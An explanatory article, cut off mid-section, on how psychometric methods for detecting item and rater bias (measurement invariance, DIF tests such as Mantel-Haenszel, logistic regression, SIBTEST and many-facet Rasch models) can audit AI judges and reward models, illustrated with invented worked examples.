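# Testing AI judges and reward models for bias with psychometric methods

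## What does it mean for a test, or a judge, to be biased?

Psychometrics is the science of measuring people with tests. Since the 1960s, psychometricians have developed statistical methods for finding out whether an exam question, a human grader or a prediction from an exam score disadvantages some group of people. Language models now also mark students' essays, score the output of other language models and supply the signal used to train new models. Whether the older methods can find bias in these systems depends first on the definition of bias, and psychometricians use more than one.

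A *judge* is a language model prompted to score, grade or compare pieces of work. It commonly either scores one piece or picks the better of two. For example, a teacher might paste in a pupil's letter to the council about a dangerous road crossing, together with a rubric (a list of scoring criteria), and get back a 3 out of 5. The pupil's mark then depends on that score. A judge might also compare two chatbots' answers to a question about a leaking tap. Adding up such comparisons over thousands of questions gives a ranking of chatbots, and these rankings help people choose which model to use or release.

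A *reward model* takes a request and a response and returns a single score. Developers train it on preference data, typically pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe without nuts and the chatbot drafts two replies, the reward model might give one 1.8 and the other 0.4. During training, the developer adjusts the chatbot to make replies like the first more likely. After training, the developer can also use the scores to choose the best of several drafts. If the reward model consistently scores recipes in short, plain sentences too low, the chatbot can learn to avoid writing them, which affects everyone who uses it.

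### Quality and the score

Judges and reward models both score a property that nobody can observe directly. The 3 out of 5 given to the pupil's letter is only evidence of how well the letter argues its case. Psychometricians call such an unobserved property *latent* and write it as θ (theta). For a person sitting an exam, θ is usually an ability. For a piece of work being judged, θ is the work's *latent quality*, the property that the score should reflect.

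Item response theory is the part of psychometrics that connects θ to results. An *item* is one scored question of a test; for a judge it is usually one line of the rubric, such as "gives at least one reason". NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, from the National Council on Measurement in Education, an American professional body, describes the theory as a mathematical model relating performance on an item to the item's characteristics and the test taker's standing on the trait. The simplest version, the Rasch model, allows each item a single characteristic, its difficulty δ (delta):

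P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Quality and difficulty lie on the same scale, and the chance of passing depends only on the difference between them. A letter whose quality equals the difficulty of the line passes half the time. If quality θ is 1.5 and difficulty δ is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the chance of passing is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. The odds of passing are then about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, equal to the difference. The logarithm of the odds is called the *logit*, and it is the unit of the scale.

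The formula has no term for who wrote the letter. Suppose the judge applies this line of the rubric more strictly to letters that use phrasing typical of second-language writers, as if δ were 1.0 for those writers and 0.5 for everyone else. A letter with θ = 1.5 would then pass 62% of the time if a second-language writer wrote it and 73% otherwise. Most psychometric work on bias is about detecting such shifts.

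Psychometricians developed these models on people's answers to test questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to its textbook on AI measurement reports that the Rasch model and a closely related model also fit AI benchmark data well, where the AI system takes the test. Rubric scores from 1 to 5, choices between two answers and reward model scores fit less well, because the standard models are designed for answers that are either right or wrong. The textbook lists a general theory for these mixed kinds of response as an unsolved problem.

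### A gap between groups

Comparing two groups' average marks without accounting for θ can mislead. Suppose a judge marks 200 letters, 100 from a *reference group* and 100 from a *focal group*, the group a bias test is meant to protect. Each letter is truly either strong or weak, and the judge passes 80% of strong letters and 30% of weak ones in both groups.

| | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
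| Strong letters | 60 | 40 |
| Weak letters | 40 | 60 |
| Strong letters that pass | 48 | 32 |
| Weak letters that pass | 12 | 18 |
| All passes | 60 | 50 |

The reference group passes 60% of the time and the focal group 50%. Psychometricians call such a raw difference *impact*. Here it comes entirely from differences in the quality of the letters, since the judge gives equally good work the same chance in both groups. Pass rates alone can't show whether a judge is biased, even when they are equal. Suppose the judge instead passed 90% of the focal group's strong letters and 40% of its weak ones. The focal group would then also have 60 passes (36 plus 24), but every letter from the reference group would have a ten-point lower chance of passing than an equally good letter from the focal group.

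Impact can still be a sign of injustice somewhere else. For example, the focal group may write weaker letters because its schools are worse. As the psychologist Anne Anastasi argued in 1961, a score can't show what caused the behaviour it reflects. Impact is a reason to look at the schools, but it doesn't show whether the judge adds a penalty of its own.

### Two questions about one score

The requirement that equally good work get equal treatment has a general form, *measurement invariance*:

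F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

X is the score, g is the group, and F gives the probability of a score at or below each possible value. The formula means that once you know the quality of the work, knowing the group tells you nothing more about the score. This condition applies to the whole distribution of scores, not only the average, so a judge that is equally generous to two groups on average but less consistent with one of them also violates it. For a single pass-or-fail item, the condition is that the groups have an equal chance of passing at every level of θ, and a violation is called *differential item functioning*, or DIF. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) takes the formula from the psychometrician William Meredith and calls it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. The paper criticizes giving language models personality and intelligence tests made for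 humans, where the model is the subject of measurement. A judge is the measuring instrument, which is much closer to the situation Meredith had in mind.

The other question is about what a score predicts. Scores are often used to predict a later outcome, called the *criterion*, such as college grades for an admissions test or perhaps an expert's later verdict for a judge. *Predictive bias* exists when the same score corresponds to different expected outcomes in different groups, whichever group benefits. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce point out in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* that the standard definition also covers the case where a minority benefits from predictions that are too high.

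The table shows that these are two different faults. Suppose a panel of experts later reads all 200 letters and sorts them without error into strong and weak. Of the 60 reference-group letters that passed, 48 are strong, or 80%. Of the 50 focal-group letters that passed, 32 are strong, or 64%. The judge satisfied measurement invariance perfectly, yet a focal-group letter that passed is less likely to be strong than a reference-group letter that passed. Someone who relied on the pooled figure of 73% would overestimate the focal group's passing letters and underestimate the reference group's. This happens only because the focal group has more weak letters, so more of them pass. To make a pass equally informative for both groups without changing the results for strong letters, the judge would have to pass 8 of the focal group's 60 weak letters instead of 18, which means treating equally weak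 work more harshly because of who wrote it.

The conflict is general. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, cite proofs by the psychometrician Roger Millsap that, in the common factor model (a standard model in which one latent trait drives all the scores), a test that satisfies one condition violates the other, apart from some unusual cases. They think psychologists should therefore stop defining bias by prediction. When groups differ in the trait, one way to equalise predictions is to add questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group. The verdict also depends on which outcome someone picks and when they measure it. The same data may even suggest bias against the majority when test scores are used to predict job performance, and against the minority when job performance is used to predict test scores.

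Those reasons are good when the score is meant to describe the work in front of the judge. They are weaker when somebody uses the score as a forecast, for instance to decide which customer-service replies can be sent without a human reading them. The company then needs to know how often a passing reply turns out to be bad, and whether that rate differs between groups of customers. Borsboom and colleagues show that a test can satisfy measurement invariance and still lead to accept-or-reject decisions with different error rates in different groups, and they do not claim that invariance settles what is fair.

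### From admissions tests to machine learning

The two definitions came out of a political dispute. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred racial discrimination by agencies and universities that receive federal money, and by employers with at least 15 staff. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts that people immediately began to ask whether admissions and employment tests broke the new law. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. She fitted one regression line (the expected outcome at each score) to everybody, and called the test biased if the line's predictions were "consistently too high or too low" for a subgroup. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little sign of bias, though larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades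 for Black students than they went on to get. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests in 1969. In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that Cleary's approach assumed the outcome measure, such as college grades, was itself unbiased. He argued that fairness depends on the inferences people draw from scores and that comparing group averages cannot establish it. Researchers proposed many rival criteria, and Richard Darlington showed in the same year that a test could meet both Cleary's and Thorndike's only if it predicted perfectly or the groups did not differ on the outcome. Research on such criteria largely stopped after 1976, and Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of them, later called the results "ultimately disappointing".

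A narrower line of work, on bias in single test questions, lasted longer. Cleary and a colleague looked for such bias as early as 1968, and in 1979 Janice Scheuneman defined an unbiased item as one that people of the same ability are equally likely to answer correctly, whatever their group. Testers could usually use the total test score to measure ability, so they no longer needed an outcome from years later that they couldn't control. Checking items this way, known as differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, became routine for test makers. Machine-learning researchers took up fairness in earnest around 2011, and several of their criteria had been proposed before. "Equality of opportunity", which Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, requires that among people who merit a positive decision, the same share receive one in every group. Cole had published an equivalent criterion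 in 1973. Hutchinson and Mitchell found no counterpart to DIF in the machine-learning literature they surveyed, and they listed it among the gaps worth filling.

The profession's current position is in the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of researchers and psychologists issue jointly. The associations announced a revision committee in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), and members of AERA, the American Educational Research Association, could still comment on proposed changes at its 2026 meeting. The 2014 text, as quoted in Smarter Balanced's *Test Fairness*, defines bias as "construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant components" of test scores that affect groups differently and also affect the reliability and validity of conclusions drawn from the scores.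 The *construct* is the property the test is meant to measure. A judge underrepresents "quality of argument" if it rewards only the number of reasons, and it adds an irrelevant component if it takes off marks for spelling. Either fault becomes bias when it affects one group more than another. This definition is close to measurement invariance, and the Standards treat predictive bias as a separate term. Fairness is broader than both. NCME's *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026) lists the absence of measurement bias as one view of fairness alongside others, such as equitable treatment during testing.

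### Agreement with human scores

Developers usually check a judge by having people score the same work and counting how often the judge's scores agree with theirs. The NCME glossary defines agreement between raters as the consistency with which they rate the same performances, which is not the same as freedom from bias.

High overall agreement with people can hide bias against a small group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers come from the reference group and 100 from the focal group, and assume for now that the human verdicts are all correct. A judge that matches those verdicts on 95% of the reference answers and 70% of the focal ones has an excellent-looking overall agreement of 92.5%, even if all 30 of its errors in the focal group are answers that it failed but should have passed. Reporting agreement for each group separately would reveal this problem, but not the bias of a judge that agrees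 90% of the time in both groups and errs upward for the reference group and downward for the focal group. Correlations can also hide bias. A judge that copies the human score and then takes one point off every answer from the focal group correlates perfectly with people within each group. The Standards, as Aguinis and colleagues quote them, call correlations "inadequate evidence" on differential prediction when groups have unequal averages or spreads.

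The human verdicts may also be wrong. If the graders mark down a dialect, a judge that reproduces their scores exactly has the same bias, and one that ignores the dialect will agree with them less. Thorndike's complaint about the criterion applies fully here. Hutchinson and Mitchell make a similar point about the SAT, which may be biased but less so than the college grades researchers checked it against.

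Even unbiased human graders can make an unbiased judge look biased if they make ordinary mistakes. The passes in the table can be read as the verdicts of human graders who treat the two groups identically but are sometimes wrong. A flawless judge scoring the same 200 letters would pass every strong one and fail every weak one. It would agree with the humans on 76% of the reference group's letters and 74% of the focal group's. Of the letters the humans passed, it would fail 20% of the reference group's and 36% of the focal group's. Of the letters the humans failed, it would pass 30% of the reference group's and 16% of the focal group's. Compared with the human verdicts, the flawless judge therefore looks harsher on the focal group, both among letters the humans passed and among those they failed. If the human verdicts were correct, a judge that really did mark the focal group down would produce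 the same figures.

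## How do the tests for item bias work?

The standard tests for differential item functioning (DIF) all compare results on an item between groups matched on ability or, for a judge, on the quality of the work. They differ mainly in how they match the groups and in what kinds of difference they can find.

In an invented example, a judge passes or fails 600 letters on the rubric line "gives at least one reason". First-language writers (the reference group) wrote 300 of them, and second-language writers (the focal group) wrote the other 300. Teachers also marked every letter on the whole rubric. The teachers' total score for each letter is the *matching variable*, the measure used to decide which letters count as equally good. The table groups these totals into three bands.

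| Teachers' total | Reference group: pass / fail | Focal group: pass / fail | Reference pass rate | Focal pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 / 35 | 30 / 120 | 30% | 20% |
| Middle | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 60% | 50% |
| High | 120 / 30 | 35 / 15 | 80% | 70% |
| All letters | 195 / 105 | 115 / 185 | 65% | 38.3% |

The raw gap is almost 27 points. Much of it arises because half of the reference group's letters are in the high band and half of the focal group's are in the low band. But within each band, the judge's pass rate is also 10 points lower for the focal group's letters.

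### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised this test for medical statistics in 1959. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to exam questions at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American test maker. The test needs only the counts in the table.

The calculation starts with the odds of passing in each band. In the low band these are 15 to 35 for the reference group and 30 to 120 for the focal group, and dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 1.71. The ratio is 1.50 in the middle band and 1.71 in the high band. The common odds ratio α is a weighted average of the three:

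α = Σ(R₁F₀ / N) / Σ(F₁R₀ / N)

R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of reference-group letters that pass and fail in a band, F₁ and F₀ are the same counts for the focal group, and N is the number of letters in the band. Every band here has 200 letters, so N cancels out. The numerator is 1,800 + 3,000 + 1,800 = 6,600 and the denominator is 1,050 + 2,000 + 1,050 = 4,100, so α is about 1.61. The odds of passing are about 61% higher for a reference-group letter than for a focal-group letter in the same band.

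Chance alone might produce such a ratio. To check, suppose the judge treats the groups alike. The low band has 45 passes among 200 letters, and the reference group wrote 50 of those letters, so it should get about 11.25 of the passes. The same reasoning gives 55 in the middle band and 116.25 in the high band, or 182.5 in total. The reference group actually has 195. The test statistic compares this excess of 12.5 with the variance that chance would produce, which is 25.6 here:

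χ² = (|195 − 182.5| − 0.5)² / 25.6 = 5.6

The 0.5 is a small correction for the fact that passes come in whole numbers. If the judge were unbiased, the value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 5.6 only about 2% of the time.

### How large is the bias?

With enough letters, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so ETS also looks at its size. It converts the odds ratio to its own scale of item difficulty, called delta, by taking −2.35·ln(α). The example gives −2.35 × 0.476 = −1.12, and the minus sign means that the line is harder for the focal group. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, set out the three classes that ETS uses:

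- A (negligible): delta is less than 1 in size, or not significantly different from zero.
- B (intermediate): delta is at least 1 in size and significantly different from zero, but doesn't meet the conditions for C.
- C (large): delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.

The standard error of delta in the example is about 0.45, so the value of −1.12 is significantly different from zero. Its size is well below 1.5, which puts the line in category B. A delta of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.53, roughly the difference between pass rates of 50% and 60%. A delta of 1.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.89, or roughly 50% against 65%.

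The conditions for C are strict. With a standard error of 0.45, the estimate has to reach about 1.75 to be significantly greater than 1, so a line whose true delta is 1.75 would get a C only about half the time. Larger samples help only partly, because a line with a true delta of exactly 1.5 will come out below 1.5 about half the time however many letters there are. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. An audit of a judge should probably include the B lines too.

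### Bias that changes with quality

The common odds ratio is a good summary when the gap between groups has the same direction and a similar size at every level of quality, which psychometricians call *uniform* DIF. In *non-uniform* DIF, the gap changes with quality and may even reverse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge has trouble following second-language writing, so its verdicts on those letters depend less on their quality. Each band has 100 letters per group. From the weakest band to the strongest, the judge passes 20, 50 and 80 of the reference group's letters and 30, 50 and 70 of the focal group's. It favors the focal group's weak letters and penalizes its strong ones, but the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1, the same as for a judge with no bias.

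In 1990 Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed using logistic regression, which can find both kinds:

logit P = b0 + b1·S + b2·G + b3·S·G

P is the chance of passing, S is the matching score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. b1 is the rise in the log-odds of passing for each extra point of S. If b3 is zero, the two groups' lines are parallel and b2 is the gap between them, so b2 measures uniform DIF. If b3 is not zero, the lines have different slopes, which is non-uniform DIF. An analyst usually fits the equation with S alone, then adds G, then adds S·G, and checks whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would.

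For the 600 letters, with the bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, b2 is about −0.48, which is the logarithm of 1.61 with the sign reversed, so the regression and the Mantel-Haenszel test agree. The estimate of b3 is below 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.25, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. For the judge whose bias reverses, b2 is zero and b3 is −0.54, more than twice its standard error. When b3 is not zero, b2 describes the gap only where S is zero, which here is the middle band, so b2 alone would again make that judge look fair.

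*Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* (Narayanan and Swaminathan, 1996) compared the methods under 384 simulated conditions. Logistic regression and SIBTEST, a method explained below, were equally powerful at finding non-uniform DIF under most conditions, while the Mantel-Haenszel test was not very effective when the gap reversed. However, only the Mantel-Haenszel test kept its false alarms within the expected limits.

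### The likelihood-ratio test

The Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression both use an observed score as a stand-in for quality. Item response methods instead estimate quality and the characteristics of the items together. They often use an extension of the Rasch model in which every item has a slope a as well as a difficulty δ:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − δ)))

The chance of passing rises more steeply with quality when a is larger. The DIF is uniform if only δ differs between the groups, and non-uniform if a differs.

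The analyst first picks some *anchor* items, which they assume to be free of bias, and fits the model to both groups at once. Each anchor has the same a and δ in both groups, but the groups' average quality may differ, so that a real difference in quality isn't mistaken for bias. The analyst then fits the model twice, once with a single a and δ for the line under study and once with separate values for each group. The version with separate values always fits at least as well, so the analyst tests whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. If there is no bias, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each extra parameter, so a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. For instance, if the log-likelihood rises from −2,310.4 to −2,305.9, the statistic is 9.0 and the analyst flags the line.

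In *Detection of Differential Item Functioning Using the Parameters of Item Response Models*, Thissen, Steinberg and Wainer (1993) compared several forms of this test with tests that divide the difference in parameters by its standard error. They wanted testers to pick the anchors using both statistics and expert judgement. Thissen admits in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis* that testers rarely choose anchors on theoretical grounds. A common shortcut is to use all the other items as anchors.

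Thissen used that shortcut on a 76-word spelling test, with data from 1,000 American students, and found significant DIF between men and women on 18 words. At the same overall spelling ability, "grenade", "shrapnel" and "artillery" were easier for men, and "velveteen", "opal" and "cherish" were easier for women. The statistic was 47 for "grenade" and 71 for "velveteen", far above the cutoff of 5.99.

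### SIBTEST and graded scores

Robin Shealy and William Stout started from an explanation of why DIF occurs. An item may depend on another ability besides the one the test is meant to measure. If two groups are equal in the intended ability but differ in the other, the item will favour one of them. For example, a judge might recognise reasons mainly by words such as "because" and "therefore", and second-language writers with equally good arguments might use those words less often.

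In *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, Shealy and Stout (1991) split the test into the suspect items and a "valid subtest", whose items they assume measure only the intended ability. They match people on the valid subtest and average the remaining difference between the groups on the suspect items. The method can test several suspect items together, which matters because small biases can add up. If each of ten lines in a rubric lowers the focal group's pass rate by 3 percentage points, an analyst who tests them one at a time may find nothing, although the group's letters pass 0.3 fewer lines on average. In *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences*, Shealy and Stout (1993) named the method SIBTEST and used it to study how biases in different items reinforce one another or cancel out.

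SIBTEST also corrects for errors in the matching score. Suppose the teachers' totals average 13 in the reference group and 9 in the focal group, and 80% of the variation in totals within each group reflects real quality. One letter from each group has a total of 11. The reference letter is below its group's average, so error has probably lowered its total, and the best estimate of its true score is 13 − 0.8 × 2 = 11.4. The focal letter is above its group's average, so error has probably raised its total, and its estimate is 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 10.6. The reference letter is therefore probably slightly better, although the totals are the same. SIBTEST adjusts both groups' pass rates to the point halfway between the estimates, 11.0. If the pass rate rises by 5 percentage points for each point of true score, a reference rate of 60% becomes 58%, a focal rate of 50% becomes 52%, and the gap shrinks from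 10 percentage points to 6.

This problem also affects the Mantel-Haenszel test. Holland and Thayer dealt with it by including the item under study in the matching score, and they proved that this fully removes the error if the Rasch model holds. The proof does not cover a judge when the matching score is a separate total from teachers, because that total leaves out the judge's own verdict. Some of the 10-point gap in the 600 letters might therefore be a real difference in quality. In Shealy and Stout's simulations, both methods kept false alarms close to 5% even when the groups' average abilities differed by a standard deviation. But the simulations used at least 1,000 people per group and tests of 25 or 40 questions, which give a much more accurate matching score than a five-line rubric.

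SIBTEST reports the size of a bias as a difference in pass rates. Shealy and Stout treat a difference of 0.05 to 0.10 on a single item as moderate and anything above 0.10 as large. They also give a rough conversion from delta, which is to divide it by −10. A delta of −1.12 would become a difference of about 0.11, or 11 percentage points, close to the 10 points in the table.

Many judges give a score from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or fail, and the simplest approach then is to compare average scores instead of pass rates. Maeda and Lu take the average difference between matched groups, giving the most weight to the ability levels where the focal group is most common, and divide it by the standard deviation of the scores. Their cut-offs are 0.17 for class B and 0.25 for class C, and both classes also require statistical significance. If second-language letters average 0.2 points less than first-language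 letters with the same total, and the standard deviation is 1, the line is class B if the difference is statistically significant. *Detecting DIF for Polytomously Scored Items* (Chang, Mazzeo and Roussos, 1995) extended SIBTEST to graded scores, and the likelihood-ratio test also works with models for more than two response categories.

### Cleaning the matching score

Tests for item bias in exams usually match people on their total score, which includes any biased items. Suppose an auditor matches letters on the judge's total, and three of the ten lines in that total mark second-language writers down. Their totals will be too low, so a second-language letter with a total of 6 will on average be better than a first-language letter with the same total. Because the auditor is comparing second-language letters with weaker ones, the three biased lines will look less biased than they are, and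 the seven fair lines may seem to favour second-language writers.

*Purification* is the usual remedy. The analyst tests every item, removes the flagged items from the matching score, and tests every item again with the new score, often repeating this until the same items are flagged each time. Frederic Lord, who brought item response theory to the study of item bias, did one round of this on 85 SAT questions in the 1970s. He first found significant differences between Black and white students on 46 questions. He then re-estimated ability from the 32 questions with the least sign of a difference, and the number of questions with significant differences fell to 38.

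Zwick's review found that purification improves detection when most of the biased items disadvantage the same group, but can worsen it when the biases balance out. Balanced biases do little harm to the total score, and removing those items shortens the test and makes the matching less accurate. Zwick recommends purification when the likely pattern is unknown. Purification also depends on some items being fair, and there are none to keep if every item has the same bias.

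### Sample sizes and repeated tests

Maeda and Lu write that a DIF analysis needs hundreds, if not thousands, of people in each group for every item. If the judge's bias is as large as it looks in the table, even a test on 600 letters would detect it only about two times in three. A test on 200 letters in the same proportions would detect it roughly one time in four, so finding no bias in a sample that small is weak evidence that the judge is unbiased.

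A judge can mark thousands of letters cheaply, but the auditor also needs a matching score for each one, which may take teachers' time. Running the judge ten times on the same letter reduces the random variation in its verdicts but still gives evidence about only one letter. Small groups are the hardest to test. Zwick thought ETS could probably relax its minimum sample sizes if it improved its flagging rules, and that combining data from several sittings of an exam would make more analyses possible.

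Testing many lines makes false flags more likely. An auditor who tests 20 fair lines at the 5% level has a 64% chance of flagging at least one, if the tests are independent. According to *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing organisation ACT, a sizeable share of flags may be false when only about 5% of items are flagged. A stricter threshold would remove some false flags but miss more items that really have DIF.

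The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a common compromise, and Thissen used it for the spelling test. The analyst sorts the items from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no bias. With m items, the limit is 0.05/m for the first p-value, 2 × 0.05/m for the second, and so on. The analyst finds the last item whose p-value is below its limit and flags it along with every item before it. This keeps the expected share of flags that are false at or below 5%.

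For the invented judge, the p-value is about 0.018, which is significant if the auditor planned to test only that line. If the auditor tested five lines and the other four showed nothing, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.01. The line would then no longer be flagged, and its class would change from B to A.

### What a flag means

A flag doesn't explain why the matched letters had different chances of passing. Suppose experts look at the flagged line and find that the judge does reward "because" and "therefore". If the teacher wants to assess only the argument, the judge is penalising letters for something irrelevant, and the teacher should change the prompt or drop the line. If the exercise is also meant to teach pupils to connect sentences clearly, the difference may be part of what the rubric should measure.

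The spelling test raises the same question. Its designers chose the words at random from a long list of English words to estimate how much of the language students could spell. "Grenade" and "velveteen" both belong on such a list. Removing all the words that one sex spells better would make the groups more comparable, but the test would represent the language less well.

Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the text of about 42,000 English and mathematics questions from American state tests, then identified the words that the predictions depended on. The models explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups they compared. Many of the words came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose, such as one branch of mathematics. Maeda and Lu suggest this may be why experts who review flagged questions so often reach no clear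 conclusion, since they are looking for a flaw in the wording that may not exist.

Flags can also show that a test measures more than one thing. Thissen describes a study of nine diagnostic criteria for borderline personality disorder, all of which had significant DIF between adolescents and adults. Adults tended to get higher ratings on four criteria, including emptiness and fear of abandonment, and adolescents on the other five, including impulsivity and uncontrolled anger. Dropping the flagged criteria could not have fixed this, since all nine were flagged. It made more sense to conclude that the criteria reflect two traits, one that tends to increase with age and one that tends to decrease. A rubric whose lines split this way may need two scores instead of one total.

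### Many groups at once

The methods described so far compare two groups. Suppose a company's AI judge marks letters on a rubric of 10 lines, and the writers have 12 different first languages. Even if the company compares each group only with one reference group, it has 110 differences to check (11 comparisons on each of 10 lines), and some of the groups will be small.

One approach is to estimate all the differences in a single model with a penalty for each one. Let d be the difference in difficulty between one group and the reference group on one line. The analyst chooses the values that maximise

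log-likelihood − λ·Σ|d|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A difference stays in the model only if it improves the fit by more than it costs, and the rest shrink to exactly zero. Statisticians call this penalty the *lasso*. With two groups, it flagged most of the same words in the spelling test as the likelihood-ratio test did, along with nine others.

The lasso treats the 110 differences as unrelated, but a line that is biased against Polish speakers is more likely to be biased against Czech speakers too. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, therefore applies a penalty called the *group exponential lasso*. The penalty for adding a difference to the model falls as the differences already included for the same line grow. Strong evidence that a line is biased against one group thus reduces the evidence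 required to include a small bias against another. In simulations, the method found small differences that the ordinary lasso missed. It could help most with groups too small to test on their own, although it will be less useful when a line is biased against only one of them.

### Comparing human and machine scoring

A rubric line may show DIF because the judge introduced a bias or because it learned one from human markers. If people and the judge have scored the same letters on the same rubric, an analyst can measure DIF in both sets of scores and subtract the human figure from the judge's. For example, if a line is 0.4 logits harder for second-language writers when teachers mark the letters and 0.9 logits harder when the judge does, the judge has added 0.5 logits.

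aiDIF, a package for the statistics language R from causalfragility-lab, performs this comparison and labels the result DASB. An item can have large DIF under both kinds of marking and a DASB of zero, which means that the machine reproduced what the people did. A DASB of zero therefore doesn't clear a judge of bias. The package works from item difficulties and slopes that other software has already estimated. By default it treats the two sets of scores as independent, but they usually agree to some extent when they come from the same letters. The default then overstates the uncertainty and may miss real differences, and users can correct this by supplying the covariance between the two sets.

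The harder problem is putting the numbers on one scale. Other software has to fit the model four times, once for each group under each kind of marking, and each fit may have a different zero point for quality. The difference between a line's difficulties in two fits therefore includes an arbitrary amount, which is the same for every line. aiDIF can estimate this amount with robust scaling, a method Peter Halpin developed for ordinary DIF analysis.

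Suppose the differences between two groups on five lines are 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 1.40. Their average is 0.69, and subtracting it would make the four similar lines look biased in one direction and the fifth in the other. Robust scaling gives each line a weight that falls as the line gets further from the rest and reaches zero for clear outliers. Here the fifth line gets no weight, the estimated shift is about 0.51, and only the fifth line still stands out after subtraction. Thissen describes simulations in which a similar method did better than the likelihood-ratio test as the share of biased items rose, and began to fail only when half the items were biased.

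aiDIF makes the same assumption about the difference between human and machine marking: on most lines, the judge has not changed the gap between the groups. If the judge is harsher than teachers on second-language writers by 0.5 logits on every line, the method treats the 0.5 as a difference between scales and removes it. Every line then has a DASB of zero.

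## When a model does the grading, what are the items, the examinees and the groups?

The roles in an exam are fixed. Pupils answer the questions and examiners mark the answers. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), a teaching module for test makers, describes an investigator who wants to measure how well people write. She measures the people, and the essay topics and raters are conditions under which she measures them. Brennan notes that researchers occasionally measure something else, such as whole school classes, and that the same mathematics still applies.

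An auditor can assign the roles in many more ways when the grader is an AI judge. If a judge marks pupils' letters, the auditor can treat the letters as the examinees and the judge as the rater. The auditor can also treat the judge as the examinee and count each letter it marks correctly as a correct response. In the table, "answer" means any piece of work that a judge scores.

| Set-up | Question it answers | Data it needs |
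|---|---|---|
| Judge as rater of answers | How good is each answer, and how strict is each judge? | Several judges, or judges and people, scoring the same answers |
| Judge as examinee, correct gradings as the test | Which judges grade best, and which answers are hard to grade? | A trusted verdict on every answer, and many judges |
| Rubric lines as items | Does a line treat equally good answers from two groups alike? | A verdict on every line, the group each answer belongs to, and a matching variable |
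| Prompt wordings as items | Do different wordings measure the same quality? | The same answers scored under several wordings |
| Writers as groups | Does the judge mark some people's work down? | Each writer's group, a matching variable, and hundreds of answers per group |
| Models that wrote the answers as groups | Does the judge favor some models, such as itself? | The model behind each answer, and a matching variable that doesn't come from the judge |
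| Prompt wordings as groups | Does a change of wording make a line stricter? | Every answer scored under both wordings |
| Humans and machines as groups | Do judges apply the rubric as people do? | People and judges scoring the same answers on the same rubric |

A reward model has no rubric lines, so it has no items of this kind.

An auditor can combine several of these set-ups. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the *many-facet Rasch model*, which adds a term for the rater. For a pass-or-fail line it is

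logit P(pass) = θ − δ − α

where α is the severity of the judge, and θ and δ are quality and difficulty as before. With θ = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, the 73% chance of passing in the plain Rasch model falls to 65% if α is 0.4. They applied a version for graded scales to social media comments that people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions. Nine language models answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments, so the groups were humans and machines.

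In this model, a bias against second-language writers can appear in two parameters. If the judge is stricter with them on one line, δ changes for that line, which is DIF. If it is stricter on every line, α changes, which psychometricians call *differential rater functioning*.

The choice of groups also determines how hard it is to match responses across groups. First- and second-language writers produce different letters, and two chatbots produce different answers, so in both cases the auditor needs a matching variable. If a judge marks the same letters under two prompt wordings, each letter is its own match. Suppose 24 letters pass a rubric line only under wording A and 10 pass it only under wording B. With each letter as its own band, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 24/10, or 2.4. Letters that get the same verdict under both wordings don't affect the ratio.

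### Graders as examinees

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, treated the judges as examinees, having 17 small language models (0.8 to 14 billion parameters) mark students' short answers to science questions. Each model received the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, and chose one of five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" or "partially correct". A model's label counted as right if it matched the experts' label. The students' answers came from two public datasets, SciEntsBank (many science topics) and Beetle (basic electricity and electronics).

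The model is a Rasch model with one addition:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b + u)))

Here θ is the grader's ability and b is the difficulty of grading that answer. The term u allows a grader to do unusually well or badly on all the answers to one question.

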